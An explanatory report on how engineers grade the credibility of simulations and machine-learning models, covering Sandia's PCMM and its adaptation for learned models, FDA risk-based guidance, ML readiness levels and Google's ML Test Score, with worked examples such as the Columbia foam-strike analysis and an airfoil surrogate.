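# Grading the credibility of learned world models and machine learning systems

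## How simulation credibility is graded, and what a learned model changes

Engineers use computer models to predict how a reactor, an aircraft or a nuclear waste store will behave under conditions they cannot easily create. A model's credibility is how much trust its predictions deserve for a stated use. Engineers have several scales for grading the evidence behind a model. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, published the best-known one in 2007. It is for simulations that solve the equations of physics. Many predictive models are now fitted to data by machine learning, and it is unclear how far the same grades apply to them.

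Credibility grading is meant to help people decide when they may act on a model's prediction without first testing it in reality. NASA faced that decision in January 2003, after foam insulation hit the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. With the crew in orbit, Boeing analysts estimated the damage with Crater, a formula for how deep debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) later reported that engineers had tested Crater on projectiles of at most 3 cubic inches, while the analysts estimated the foam's volume at about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted that result because Crater had overstated the damage in the small-projectile tests and because the formula left out the tile's denser lower layer.

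The fatal hole was in the wing's leading edge, which is made of a different material. A similar formula, calibrated on ice, indicated penetration there at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one scenario the foam hit at 21 degrees, but the analysts judged that it would not penetrate because foam is less dense than ice. Nobody had test evidence for or against these numbers at that size of debris. Crater had a good record for small pieces of ice but no record for large blocks of foam. This is why engineers grade a model together with its context of use, meaning the decision it informs, the conditions it will be used in, and how much the decision depends on it.

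### Six elements, four levels

Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007) wrote *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* for people who solve partial differential equations, which describe how quantities change in space and time, as in heat flow, fluid motion and stressed materials. They rejected their colleagues' habits of ranking simulations by how much physics went into them and vouching for a result because they trusted the scientist who produced it. Under their Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM), an assessor grades six kinds of evidence, called elements, separately.

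| Element | What the assessor wants to know | What the top level takes |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | How much of the real object does the model simplify or omit? | Geometry "as built", including gaps and fasteners |
| Physics and material model fidelity | How far do the equations rest on physical law, and how far on fitting? | Physics-based models throughout, with little calibration |
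| Code verification | Does the software correctly implement the intended mathematics? | Rigorous benchmark tests of every important algorithm |
| Solution verification | How much numerical or human error is in this result? | Small estimated error on all important outputs, and independent reruns |
| Validation | How carefully has anyone compared predictions with experiments? | Comparisons for all important outputs, under conditions close to the real use |
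| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Which uncertainties matter, and what do they do to the prediction? | Comprehensive treatment without significant assumptions |

Verification checks whether a code solves its equations correctly, while validation compares its results with the real world. For code verification, an analyst runs the code on a problem with a known answer, using finer and finer meshes (the grids of points at which the code computes its solution). The error should shrink at the rate theory predicts. With a second-order method, halving the mesh spacing should cut the error to a quarter, and a slower rate points to a bug or a mesh that is still too coarse.

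Solution verification means estimating the numerical error in a particular result when the exact answer is unknown. Suppose a second-order code gives a peak temperature of 108 degrees on a coarse mesh and 102 degrees on a mesh twice as fine. If the finer mesh has a quarter of the coarse mesh's error, as the theoretical rate predicts, the 6-degree gap is three times the finer mesh's error. That error is then about 2 degrees, and the true solution of the equations is near 100. This method, called Richardson extrapolation, requires an equation, a mesh and a known convergence rate.

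Validation means comparing a model's predictions with independent observations of the real system, for a stated use. The US Department of Defense defines it more broadly, to include whether the model is accurate enough for its intended use, and allows comparison with expert opinion or another code. Oberkampf and colleagues kept the narrow definition because they had seen the broad one cause misunderstandings between people presenting results and people using them. Uncertainty quantification (UQ) means identifying the sources of prediction error and estimating their combined size, including at conditions where nobody has run an experiment.

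Each element gets a maturity level from 0 to 3, and the six grades together form the maturity profile of one model for one context of use. Level 0 rests on individual judgement. Informal assessment earns level 1 and some formal assessment level 2, while level 3 takes formal assessment with independent reviewers for essentially everything. (The 2007 document is inconsistent about level 2: its summary has external reviewers at that stage and its main text internal ones.)

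In the uncertainty quantification (UQ) element, for example, analysts at level 0 run the model with fixed inputs and perhaps try a few what-if cases. At level 1 they identify uncertain inputs and carry that uncertainty through the model to see how much the output varies, but they make strong assumptions, such as that every input follows a bell curve and varies independently of the others.

At level 2, analysts must also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is real variation, such as weld strengths that differ from joint to joint. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing the exact value of a strength that is the same for every joint. Both can produce the same spread in a calculation, but if the strengths vary, a few joints in a thousand may fail, whereas if all the joints share one unknown strength, either all of them hold or all of them break.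 Level 2 also requires a quantitative sensitivity analysis of most parameters, which ranks them by their effect on the output. At level 3, analysts also account for the possibility that the equations are wrong, examine the uncertainty that extrapolation adds, and show that their sampling error is small.

Higher levels take more resources, and not every decision justifies them. Oberkampf and colleagues match level 0 with low-consequence work such as scoping studies, and level 1 with moderate consequences and preliminary design. Levels 2 and 3 are both for high-consequence systems, but at level 3 the decision rests mainly on the simulation, as when an organisation certifies a system without fully testing it. Acquesta's 2024 slides, *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, show that Sandia still interprets the scale this way.

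The project therefore sets the required grades after the assessment. In the 2007 worked example, the assessors give a model grades of 1, 2, 1, 0, 1 and 0, in the order of the table above, and the project requires 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The model meets the requirements for physics and code verification but falls two levels short on solution verification and three on UQ.

Validation and UQ can score at most two levels above the lower of the two verification grades, so a model with level 0 in solution verification cannot score above level 2 in validation, however good the experiments. The cap exists because a comparison with experiment tests the physics only if numerical error is small. Otherwise a good match may come from a bug and a modelling mistake that happen to cancel.

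### What a PCMM grade leaves out

Oberkampf and colleagues insist that a maturity profile does not show whether the predictions are accurate enough, or whether the engineered system meets its requirements. An accurate model can describe a dangerous design. They deliberately left out accuracy requirements because these change with the budget, the schedule and the decision maker's tolerance for risk. Users still took higher grades to mean better accuracy. In response, Oberkampf and colleagues give an example in which analysts raise the UQ grade from 0 to 1 and discover that variation in weld strength has a large effect on the result. The predictions are as accurate as before, but the decision maker now knows about an existing weakness.

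They also advise against averaging the grades, which they compare to computing the strength of a chain by averaging its links. Managers who insist on a summary should see the minimum and maximum beside the mean.

Who does the grading also matters. The PCMM report calls for people with detailed knowledge of each element to fill in the table, and they will often belong to the project. It warns against recording a status that would "look good" in a programme review, but little prevents this below level 3. Later Sandia work is more modest about the grades. *V&V Credibility* (Beghini and Mullins, 2019) presents PCMM as a tool for planning and discussion, "not a final report card", and notes that completing every planned activity does not make a model fully credible.

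### Models that come from data

A learned model is one whose behaviour comes mainly from fitting to data. It is a flexible formula f(x; θ) that turns an input x into a prediction, where θ stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A large neural network has billions of them. To train the model, a developer collects examples, each pairing an input xᵢ with a known output yᵢ, and chooses a loss, a number that measures how badly the model fits them. A common choice for n examples is the mean squared error:

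L(θ) = (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)²

An optimisation algorithm then adjusts θ in many small steps to reduce L. A model can fit its training data closely and still fail on new examples, so the developer holds back some examples as test data and measures the error on those.

Test data usually come from the same source as the training data, so a good test score is evidence only about similar conditions. Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the conditions in use. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) uses the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland as its running example. A model trained only on recent conditions there may forecast the ice in 2100 poorly. The formula used to assess the foam strike on Columbia faced the same kind of shift, though it had far fewer adjustable numbers than a learned model.

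The glacier example also uses a surrogate model, a fast learned model that approximates a slow simulation. In the study behind the example, researchers generated data with a simplified ice-flow simulation and trained a neural network to predict the glacier's velocity from its thickness and its friction against the ground. A surrogate makes it practical to do the thousands of runs that UQ can take.

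A world model predicts how an environment changes in response to actions. A self-driving car's world model might take recent camera images and a steering command and predict the next images. Guaranteed-safe AI, a group of proposals to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification, relies on such models because the proof holds only relative to a world model.

### Where the old elements lose their object

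Jakeman and colleagues describe conventional simulation as deductive. The modeller derives equations from conservation laws and physical properties, then uses measurements to calibrate uncertain quantities such as the friction under a glacier. Machine learning is inductive and extracts relationships from data, though these may not be causal. Data therefore supply most of the content of a learned model, whereas in a simulation they tune a structure already justified on other grounds.

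A learned model first loses credit on the physics element. PCMM puts any "fully empirical" model, one that consists entirely of statistical fits, at level 0 and rules out using it beyond the range of its calibration data. The warning about extrapolation is sound, but the grade is nearly useless for learned models because a careful one and a careless one both get 0.

Code verification is only partly possible for a learned model. Programmers can still check that the software computes the loss and updates the parameters correctly, but they cannot check the finished model against the function it should compute, because nobody has written that function down. Convergence tests are also harder to interpret. Jakeman and colleagues point out that neural networks have no known convergence rates outside special cases, that no general recipe exists for enlarging a network as the data grow, and that the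 error often stops falling because the optimiser has settled on a mediocre solution. An analyst who sees the error level off therefore cannot easily tell a bug from ordinary training behaviour.

Solution verification is even harder to apply to a purely learned model, because there is no mesh to refine and the temperature calculation above has no counterpart. Developers usually report the error on test data instead. Jakeman and colleagues call this insufficient, since one test score does not show how the error would change with more data or a larger model. Under the rule that ties the elements together, an assessor who grades solution verification at 0 because there is nothing to refine also caps validation and UQ at level 2. Read literally, PCMM could never give a purely learned model the profile it associates with certification, even after years of successful prediction.

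Validation and UQ carry over better to learned models, since anyone can compare a prediction with an observation, whatever produced the prediction. Both become harder, though. UQ must also cover errors from training on a finite, noisy sample and from imperfect optimisation. The term "cross-validation" can also mislead, because in machine learning it means estimating accuracy on data that resemble the training data, which falls well short of validation for a stated use.

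How much of the usual credibility evidence is missing depends on the type of model. Analysts can still check a physics-informed neural network against the known equation it was trained to satisfy. They can run a surrogate and the original simulation on the same inputs and measure the difference, although the surrogate's credibility then depends on the simulation's. They can check a world model trained on recordings only against those recordings and any new observations, so most of the evidence for its credibility has to come from validation.

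NASA's (2026) handbook for its simulation standard includes guidance on AI models and treats data pedigree as a separate credibility factor. At Sandia, Acquesta acknowledges that machine learning models "do not start with equations" but argues that similar principles still apply. Acquesta proposes keeping a PCMM-style table but changing several of its elements.

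## Translating the six elements for learned models

In the version of PCMM that Sandia's researchers adapted for machine learning, an assessor still collects evidence under six headings. The researchers focus on scientific machine learning, in which a learned model supplements or replaces a physical simulation, because Acquesta thinks Sandia's thirty years of experience with simulations apply most naturally there. Sandia News' *Ensure machine learning results are accurate* lists the new headings with a question for each.

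| PCMM element | Adapted element | Question for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Data representation | Do the data represent the population well enough for training, testing and validation? |
| Physics and material model fidelity | Domain awareness | Which physical phenomena must the model preserve, and does it capture them? |
| Code verification | Code correctness | Can the developers assure the quality of the software? |
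| Solution verification | Solution explainability | Can the model's customers get an explanation of its solutions? |
| Validation | Validation | Do predictions agree with true values that the developers kept out of training? |
| Uncertainty quantification | Uncertainty quantification | Which sources of uncertainty can anyone reduce or remove, and which will remain? |

Data take the place of geometry because a learned model has no other description of the object. An engineer draws a pump to simulate it, but someone training a network to predict the pump's temperature supplies only past records, so the assessor has to find out whether those records include the pump running dry. For a surrogate, the assessor also has to grade the geometry of the parent simulation, because anything missing from that geometry is also missing from the surrogate.

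Domain awareness fixes the flaw that put learned models at level 0 for physics however carefully they were built. An assessor can now credit a model that obeys known laws even if nobody derived it from them. Oldfield (2023), in *Scientific ML for National Security*, explains that the new name is broader because people also use machine learning outside physics. In an epidemic model, for example, anyone who leaves the infected group must move to another group.

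Validation and UQ keep their names, and the summary of a talk by Acquesta marks both as "unchanged", but the work has changed more than the names. The validation question in the table is weaker than the old one. A developer who sets aside a random tenth of the training data can answer yes to it, whereas the top PCMM level requires comparisons under conditions close to the real use. The unsolved problems listed in Acquesta's 2024 slides include the mismatch between how machine learning developers train and test their models and how engineers calibrate and validate theirs.

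Uncertainty quantification (UQ) has to cover more sources of error when a model has a learned component. Acquesta's example is a standard epidemic model, with equations for how people move between susceptible, infected and recovered groups. Those equations leave out quarantine, so Acquesta adds a neural network that learns the missing term from data. This should reduce the error from incomplete equations, but the analyst now has to combine uncertainty about the disease's rates with uncertainty about the network's parameters, architecture and numerical error, and then account for whatever the equations still leave out.

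### What became of solution verification

Sandia's versions all have six elements but treat solution verification differently. *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction on NACA 0012 Airfoil* (Kirsch, Fathi and Rider, 2024) works from a version Acquesta presented at a conference in 2022. It keeps code verification and solution verification as separate elements, adding only that explainability plays a part in verification. In the undated Sandia News list, explainability replaces solution verification. Oldfield's 2023 slides and Acquesta's 2024 slides merge the two kinds of verification into one element, "code/solution evaluation", and list explainability as a separate element.

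The choice matters because solution verification produces an error estimate, such as the 2 degrees in the temperature example, and an explanation does not. Suppose a developer stops training the pump network too early and every prediction comes out 10 percent too low. A tool that ranks the inputs by influence may still give a sensible account of each prediction, with the pump's load first and the air temperature second, and users could follow it without noticing the error. Explanations can expose other faults that a low test error may hide, such as a model's reliance on a sensor's serial number, so there is good reason to collect them in addition to an error estimate, as in the 2023 and 2024 versions.

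Merging the two kinds of verification also loses information. In the worked example from 2007, the model scored 1 for code verification and 0 for solution verification. With one merged element, an assessor would have to give both a single grade, and the manager reading it could not tell whether to pay for software tests or better error estimates. Neither Oldfield nor Acquesta restates the rule that caps validation and UQ according to the lower verification grade, so it is unclear which new element, if any, should set the cap. Their slides give no maturity levels for the new elements, though Sandia researchers have separately proposed levels for explainability.

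Acquesta calls code/solution evaluation "one of the hardest elements to define". People often support neural networks by citing the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees, roughly, that a large enough network can match any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as desired. Acquesta points out that this is necessary but in practice not sufficient. The theorem guarantees that good parameters exist, but training may settle on poor ones. It also gives no convergence rate like the one analysts rely on in a mesh test. Oldfield suggests dropping the word "verification" for learned models and drawing more on the methods machine learning practitioners already use.

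The epidemic model gives some idea of what the merged element could contain. Acquesta generated artificial data from a network whose parameters were known, trained the model on only some of the quantities, and checked whether training recovered the known values. It did, even with limited data, but it failed when the only data were the final number of recovered people, because many different epidemics end with the same total.

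Testing the network on artificial data is close to a code verification test with a known answer. A developer can learn from it, before any real data arrive, that the planned measurements will be too few. Because the artificial data came from a model of the same form as the network, the test does not show that the network suits the real disease.

### A surrogate for an airfoil

Kirsch, Fathi and Rider applied the adapted elements to the NACA 0012 airfoil, a symmetrical wing section that NASA offers as a validation case for turbulence models. They trained a neural network on simulation results as a surrogate to predict the lift and drag coefficients at various angles to the oncoming air. These coefficients measure the two forces in a form that does not depend on the wing's size.

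They began with the parent simulation, where the old methods still apply. They estimated its numerical error with successively finer meshes, the largest with 3.84 million cells, and compared its results with wind-tunnel measurements. They then trained the network on 90 percent of the simulation results and tested it on the other 10 percent, after also trying 80/20 and 70/30 splits.

A score from a tenth of a small dataset is unreliable, so they also used repeated cross-validation. They divided the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and rotated until every part had served as the test. They did this three times, for 30 trainings in total. The average root mean square error, the square root of the loss defined earlier, was on the order of 1×10⁻⁴ for both coefficients. The drag coefficient of this airfoil is around 0.01 at small angles, so if the error is in the coefficient's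 own units, it is about 1 percent of the drag and a far smaller share of the lift. The score may slightly overstate the network's accuracy, because they chose its size for the highest average accuracy on the same data they used to score it.

A low cross-validation error here means that the network imitates the simulation well. Its error against the real airflow has two parts:

surrogate − experiment = (surrogate − simulation) + (simulation − experiment)

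Cross-validation measures only the surrogate's error against the simulation it was trained on. Suppose the wind tunnel gives a drag coefficient of 0.0100, the simulation 0.0110 and the surrogate 0.0111. The surrogate differs from the simulation by 0.0001 and from the wind tunnel by 0.0011, so ten elevenths of its error against the wind tunnel comes from the simulation. Kirsch and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their surrogate's error against experiment was moderate and closely followed the trend of the simulation's error, and they concluded that most of it came from the simulation. Training on more simulation results would not help, since the surrogate would only reproduce the same mistakes more closely. They suggest correcting the bias as future work.

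The wind-tunnel data also needed checking. The NASA experimenters had stuck grit to the airfoil to make the flow turbulent. Kirsch and colleagues compared three grades of grit and found that the data from two agreed well, while the data from the coarsest, which wrapped around the leading edge, did not. According to NASA's report, wrap-around grit cut the maximum lift-to-drag ratio by 20 to 30 percent. An analyst who validated the same network against the coarse-grit data would have reached a different verdict.

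Solution verification for the network itself was the one element with no obvious method. Kirsch and colleagues trained the network several times and used the variation in its predictions between runs to estimate numerical uncertainty. This captures the effect of random choices in training but misses any error that all the runs share. If the network is too small for the problem, every run may be wrong by nearly the same amount, and the narrow spread will understate the error.

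The estimate matters because it feeds the validation. Kirsch, Rider and Fathi's *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, a follow-up, uses the approach of V&V 20, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). In that standard an analyst takes the comparison error E, the prediction minus the measurement, and sets it against a validation uncertainty:

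u_val² = u_num² + u_input² + u_D²

The three terms are the uncertainties from numerical error, the model's inputs and the experimental data. The model's own error then probably lies within E ± u_val. If an assessor puts run-to-run variability in u_num but misses an error shared by all the runs, the band will be too narrow. The 2024 study also excluded input uncertainty. If the airfoil in the tunnel sat a tenth of a degree off its stated angle, the lift would change, and an assessor who left out u_input would attribute that change to model error.

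Kirsch and colleagues use the elements as a checklist. In their conclusions, they describe the work they did under the headings, including a datasheet on the origin and limits of the training data, but give no maturity level for any element. The checklist was still useful, because a machine learning study could easily have stopped at the cross-validation score of 1×10⁻⁴ and missed the much larger error against experiment. But experienced simulation analysts would probably have checked this error without a new table, and the case doesn't show whether two assessors with the same evidence would agree on a grade.

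The case was also easy, with two outputs, a trustworthy equation behind the data and published measurements to compare against. In the follow-up, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi vary the air speed and the Reynolds number (roughly, the ratio of inertia to viscosity in the flow) as well as the angle. They compare the network's performance near the edges of the training data with its performance well inside them, and hold back some points to test their estimate of the validation error. Extrapolation requires these checks, but the abstract gives no results.

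### Recommendations without grades

Jakeman and colleagues make 16 recommendations in four groups instead of assigning grades. They wanted to start a discussion about good practice among researchers who publish scientific machine learning, and they say they did not want a rigid checklist.

| Group | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | State the model's purpose and prior knowledge; specify the conditions for verification, calibration, validation and application; choose the outputs that matter; choose and document the model's structure |
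| Verification | Test the code on idealised problems; test the solution on realistic benchmarks |
| Validation | Calibrate probabilistically; validate against requirements specific to the purpose; quantify prediction uncertainty |
| Continuous credibility building | Document the data; document how they were processed; measure sensitivity to training choices; document the choice of hyperparameters (settings such as the number of layers); test the software and make results reproducible; compare with alternative models; explain how the model predicts |

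Following the recommendation to specify conditions shows how evidence becomes scarcer between verification and the decision. For the Greenland glacier, researchers can verify the whole state of the ice on simple problems with known solutions. They calibrate on measured surface velocities by adjusting the friction under the ice, without changing the network's parameters. They validate on how fast the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, has moved in the last decade. They then use the model to predict the glacier's mass in 2100, for which there are no observations. The physical processes also become more complicated at each stage.

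Jakeman and colleagues separate code verification from solution verification and place explanation in the last group, with documentation practices. This is a reason not to replace solution verification with explainability. They also observe that interpretability has no universal definition and varies between disciplines, which would make it hard to grade. Even a linear model, the usual example of an interpretable model, is hard to read when it has thousands of coefficients.

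Neither PCMM's elements nor Sandia's new ones include a comparison with alternatives. An assessor could give a neural network high grades on every element without asking whether a simpler method would do as well. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of 76 machine learning papers on the equations of fluid flow, 79 percent of which claimed to beat standard methods based on comparisons with weak ones. Of 232 abstracts in the same review, 94.8 percent reported only positive results. A decision maker reading such papers would gain more from a fair comparison than from a better explanation of the network.

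They treat trustworthiness as a spectrum and expect a study to mature as it works through the groups, but the list doesn't show how far a given model has come. They leave stakeholders to decide what accuracy is acceptable, and give the example of predicting sea-level change to within 1 percent of the mean. This approach suits an author writing up a study but gives little help to a programme manager who must quickly decide whether the evidence is enough.

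### Matching the evidence to the risk

Under PCMM, assessors grade the evidence and the project then decides which grades it needs. Under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a drug company instead assesses the risk first and then plans enough evidence to match it. The guidance covers AI models that produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not models for discovering drugs.

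The process has seven steps. The company defines the question it wants to answer and the model's context of use, then assesses the model's risk. It writes a plan for establishing credibility, carries it out, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and determines whether the model is adequate for its context of use. The FDA took the ideas behind the first three steps from V&V 40, an ASME standard for physics-based models of medical devices.

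Model risk in the third step combines two ratings. Model influence is how much weight the model's output carries relative to other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The FDA illustrates both ratings with two hypothetical drugs.

Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who will go home after the dose. That choice relies only on the model, so the model's influence is high. A wrong choice could mean that someone has the reaction far from treatment, so the consequence is also high. Because both are high, the model risk is high.

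An AI system checks photographs of every vial of Drug B for the right fill volume. The consequence of an error is again high, because a wrong volume can lead to wrong doses. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium.

The FDA may ask for everything on its list of evidence and more for a high-risk model, and very little for some low-risk models. The list covers the model's design, the origin and relevance of its data, the training method, and performance on independent test data with confidence intervals. If a person works with the model, the company should test the two together. The list includes code verification in the ordinary sense of checking that the software is free of errors. It does not name solution verification, and the closest item is a remark that repeatability studies may help quantify uncertainty.

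If the credibility falls short, the company can collect stronger evidence, train on more data, add controls, change its modelling approach, or revise or give up the context of use. It can also reduce the model's influence by bringing in other evidence. For Drug A, that might be a blood test shortly after the dose, so that the decision no longer rests on the model alone. The company would then need less evidence for the model, even though the model would be no more accurate than before. A PCMM profile alone cannot show this option, because it grades the evidence for the model and not the other evidence used in the decision.

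The FDA stops both examples after the third step, saying that the right evidence depends on the details of each drug programme. It wants stricter performance criteria for riskier models but gives no figures. So a company knows that the model for Drug A is high risk but has to find out in meetings with the agency what requirements the model must meet. The ratings also depend on judgement, and a company has an incentive to rate its model's influence low.

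The guidance is still a draft. The FDA's drug centre describes it as one in *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and no final version appears in the FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which covers 12 January to 20 October 2026. On the same page as its description of the draft, the centre reports experience with more than 500 submissions that had AI components between 2016 and 2023. In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten shared principles for AI in drug development.

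The drug centre has planned narrower documents for 2026. The FDA's February *CDER Guidance Agenda* (2026) includes one on the quality of AI in drug manufacturing, and *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the centre has since added one on software assurance for AI-based systems. The agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have left. Tala Fakhouri, the drug centre contact named in the 2025 draft, told Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, that it was unclear who now leads AI work across the agency.

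### The standard that engineers are waiting for

ASME has standards for validating simulations and judging models of medical devices, but it does not appear to have published one for machine learning. Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who chairs ASME's machine learning subcommittee, VVUQ 70, reports in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* that the group has recently shifted its priorities to writing a credibility framework for learned models. Acquesta, a member of ASME's wider committee on verification and validation, has been helping to define verification, validation, UQ and credibility for machine learning.

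Kaizer is not convinced that learned models need their own framework. Engineers have fitted formulas to data for more than a century, and Kaizer asks what is new about machine learning. Kaizer's proposal covers only models that predict physical values. Sandia's researchers start from the evidence that suits a physical simulation and look for substitutes where it does not apply. Kaizer instead starts from data-driven models in general and treats a physics-based model as a special case, in which the modeller knows more than the current data show. One framework would then serve both, and a physical simulation would get credit for its equations because they are extra information.

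Kaizer also objects that most credibility frameworks rest on experience and expert judgement, so they may miss kinds of error that nobody has met before. This objection applies to PCMM's elements, which grew out of decades of work with simulations, and to the adapted ones. Kaizer proposes instead to state as axioms what must be true of any credible model, and to have an assessor judge whether someone can reasonably demonstrate each one. The assessor would still need judgement to decide what counts as a reasonable demonstration, and the scheme could miss errors that its axioms don't cover. Kaizer's abstract does not list the axioms, and the conference programme records the work as a presentation without a paper.

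## Readiness levels and rubrics for machine learning systems

PCMM and the schemes derived from it grade the evidence for one model's predictions, but a model with good evidence can still fail because of problems in the system around it. Booking.com had a model that recommended departure airports to people looking for flights, and tests had shown that it worked. Then one of its input datasets failed, and the model began to suggest the most popular airport in the data. Separate teams had developed the model, maintained the data and owned the page where the suggestions appeared, and nobody clearly owned the whole system. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (Castelli, Chouliaras and Goldenberg, 2025) reports that a later review found gaps in ownership, testing and monitoring. Without those gaps, somebody could have noticed the fault sooner.

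Companies and space agencies have built schemes that grade a whole system (the model and its data pipelines, software and monitoring) and how people build and run it.

### From idea to operation in ten levels

In the 1970s, NASA began rating how far a new technology had moved from an idea to proven use in space, and in the 1990s it settled on a scale of technology readiness levels from 1 to 9. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) adapted the scale to learned models in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*. They thought most machine learning teams rushed from a trained model to deployment, but that the full spacecraft process would be excessive for them. Their version, Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels (MLTRL), has ten levels.

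| Level | Stage | What the team does | What the reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First principles | Works out the idea and its mathematics, perhaps without data | Validity and novelty; the research lead is the only reviewer |
| 1 | Goal-oriented research | Runs small experiments on sample or synthetic data | Scientific rigour |
| 2 | Proof of principle | Tests the method in simulated conditions and writes formal requirements | Whether the results support the earlier claims and others can reproduce them |
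| 3 | System development | Rewrites the code as a sound prototype | Software practice and version control |
| 4 | Proof of concept | Tries the method on real data for a real application | Usefulness, data quality, security and privacy |
| 5 | Capability | Hands the technology from researchers to a product team | Whether the checks planned at Level 2 are complete |
| 6 | Application development | Writes product-quality code and tests it on shifted data | Code, product requirements and legal compliance |
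| 7 | Integration | Connects it to existing systems and tests critical scenarios | Data pipelines, test suites and ethics |
| 8 | Flight-ready | Runs the finished system under expected conditions | Every requirement, before a decision to deploy |
| 9 | Deployment | Monitors and updates the system | Signs of decline, at regular intervals |

Each level ends in a gated review, a meeting where a panel either lets the technology advance or lists the work that remains. Engineers join the panel at Level 3, and by Level 8 everyone with a stake in the system should be represented. No level explicitly calls for an independent panel, whereas PCMM's top level does.

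The team also keeps a TRL Card, a running summary of the system's owners, data, assumptions and known weaknesses. Lavin and colleagues show the card for a system that helps specialists find cancer in images of brain tissue. The card lists the system at level 4, with accuracy above 0.97 on the five main types of brain cancer. According to the card, new images must come from exactly the same sensors as the training images, and a human expert must stay involved. A hospital with a different scanner could learn from the card, but not from the level alone, that the 0.97 may not apply to its own images.

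A system takes the level of its least mature part. If a recycling app combines an image classifier at Level 8 with a generator of artificial training images at Level 5, the app is at Level 5. PCMM also avoids averaging, but it reports all six grades, whereas the app's level alone does not show which part is least mature.

Projects can also move down the scale, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. A team that finds a technical gap while fitting parts together may return a component from Level 4 to Level 2 for more research. A review panel may also send a component back, often because priorities or funds have changed. The scheme requires any change to a deployed version to go back to Level 7 or earlier. A component that goes back must pass the reviews again on its way up. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the grade harder to interpret, because an outsider who sees a component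 drop from Level 6 to Level 4 doesn't know whether somebody found a fault or the money ran out.

Teams may also start above the lowest level. For example, a team that uses a ready-made object recogniser can enter at Level 3 but may not skip any levels after that. Its reviewers will see how the recogniser performs on the team's own data but may know little about how someone else trained it.

Each entry in the requirements document carries a risk figure:

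risk = p(failure) × value

A component's score is its value, a whole number from 1 to 10, multiplied by its probability of failing. A component of value 8 with a 5 percent chance of failing scores 0.4, the same as one of value 2 with a 20 percent chance. The failure probability of a learned component depends on the inputs it will receive, and estimating it requires the kind of evidence that PCMM's validation and uncertainty elements cover.

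### Sorting meteors from fireflies

One of the case studies is CAMS, a NASA project that has used hundreds of off-the-shelf security cameras to record meteors since 2010. Scientists originally collected the hard disks and separated meteors from planes, birds and clouds by hand. In 2017 a team set out to train a model to do the sorting.

At Level 1 the team studied what distinguishes a meteor from a satellite, the tail lights of a plane, or the eyes of a cat looking into the camera. The Level 4 panel, which included domain scientists, product managers and machine learning researchers, pressed the team to compare its model with existing baselines and helped it deal with imbalanced data. At Level 5 the team built a website where users could check the model's predictions. Close to deployment, it tried a technique for learning from the project's unlabelled recordings, which slightly improved test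 scores. It sent that feature back to Level 7 so that the rest of the system could go ahead. After deployment the team had to watch for local problems, such as fireflies and bugs that the model mistook for meteors at stations in Australia and New Zealand.

The camera network grew sixfold and discovered ten new meteor showers. Lavin and colleagues credit the reviews with catching problems that the team would probably have overlooked. That is plausible for the baseline comparison, which is easy to skip. But they give no rate of missed meteors or false alarms, and nobody ran the same project without the levels. The project also began three years before Lavin presented the levels at a 2020 workshop, so its stages may have been matched to the levels partly in hindsight.

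### Google's 28 tests

*The ML Test Score*, a rubric that Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google published in 2017, is quicker to apply. It lists 28 tests in four groups of seven. The tests are meant mainly for models that retrain continuously and answer requests within moments, such as those that predict clicks on advertisements.

A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting and sharing the results. It earns a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The team adds up the points in each group, and its final score is the lowest of the four sums. A hypothetical team might score as follows.

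| Group | Two of its seven tests | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Features and data | Every input helps the predictions; the data pipeline protects privacy | 5 |
| Model development | A simpler model is not better; quality is sufficient for every important subgroup | 4.5 |
| Infrastructure | Training is reproducible; the team can quickly restore an earlier model | 4 |
| Monitoring | Inputs have the same values in training and in use; prediction quality has not fallen | 1 |

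The score is min(5, 4.5, 4, 1) = 1, which Breck and colleagues interpret as a sign of possible serious holes in reliability. The average of the four groups is about 3.6, which would fall in a band they consider appropriate for mission-critical systems. The team got its single monitoring point by running two tests by hand. Automating both would raise the score to 2, while perfecting the infrastructure instead would leave it at 1. Breck and colleagues acknowledge that using the minimum may discourage engineers whose work leaves the total unchanged.

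Because the final score is the lowest of the group scores, it exposes a neglected group of tests but can hide a single neglected test. Breck and colleagues single out one test as perhaps the most important and least implemented, the check that inputs have the same values in training and in use. Suppose a shop's model uses each customer's average spending. One program may compute the average from stored records for training, while another computes it live. If only one of them subtracts refunds, the average means something different in use than it did in training. Errors of this kind caused production problems for many Google teams. All tests carry equal weight, so a team could automate the other six monitoring tests, skip this check and still have 6 points in the group. If its other groups scored at least as high, the system would be rated "exceptional", the top band.

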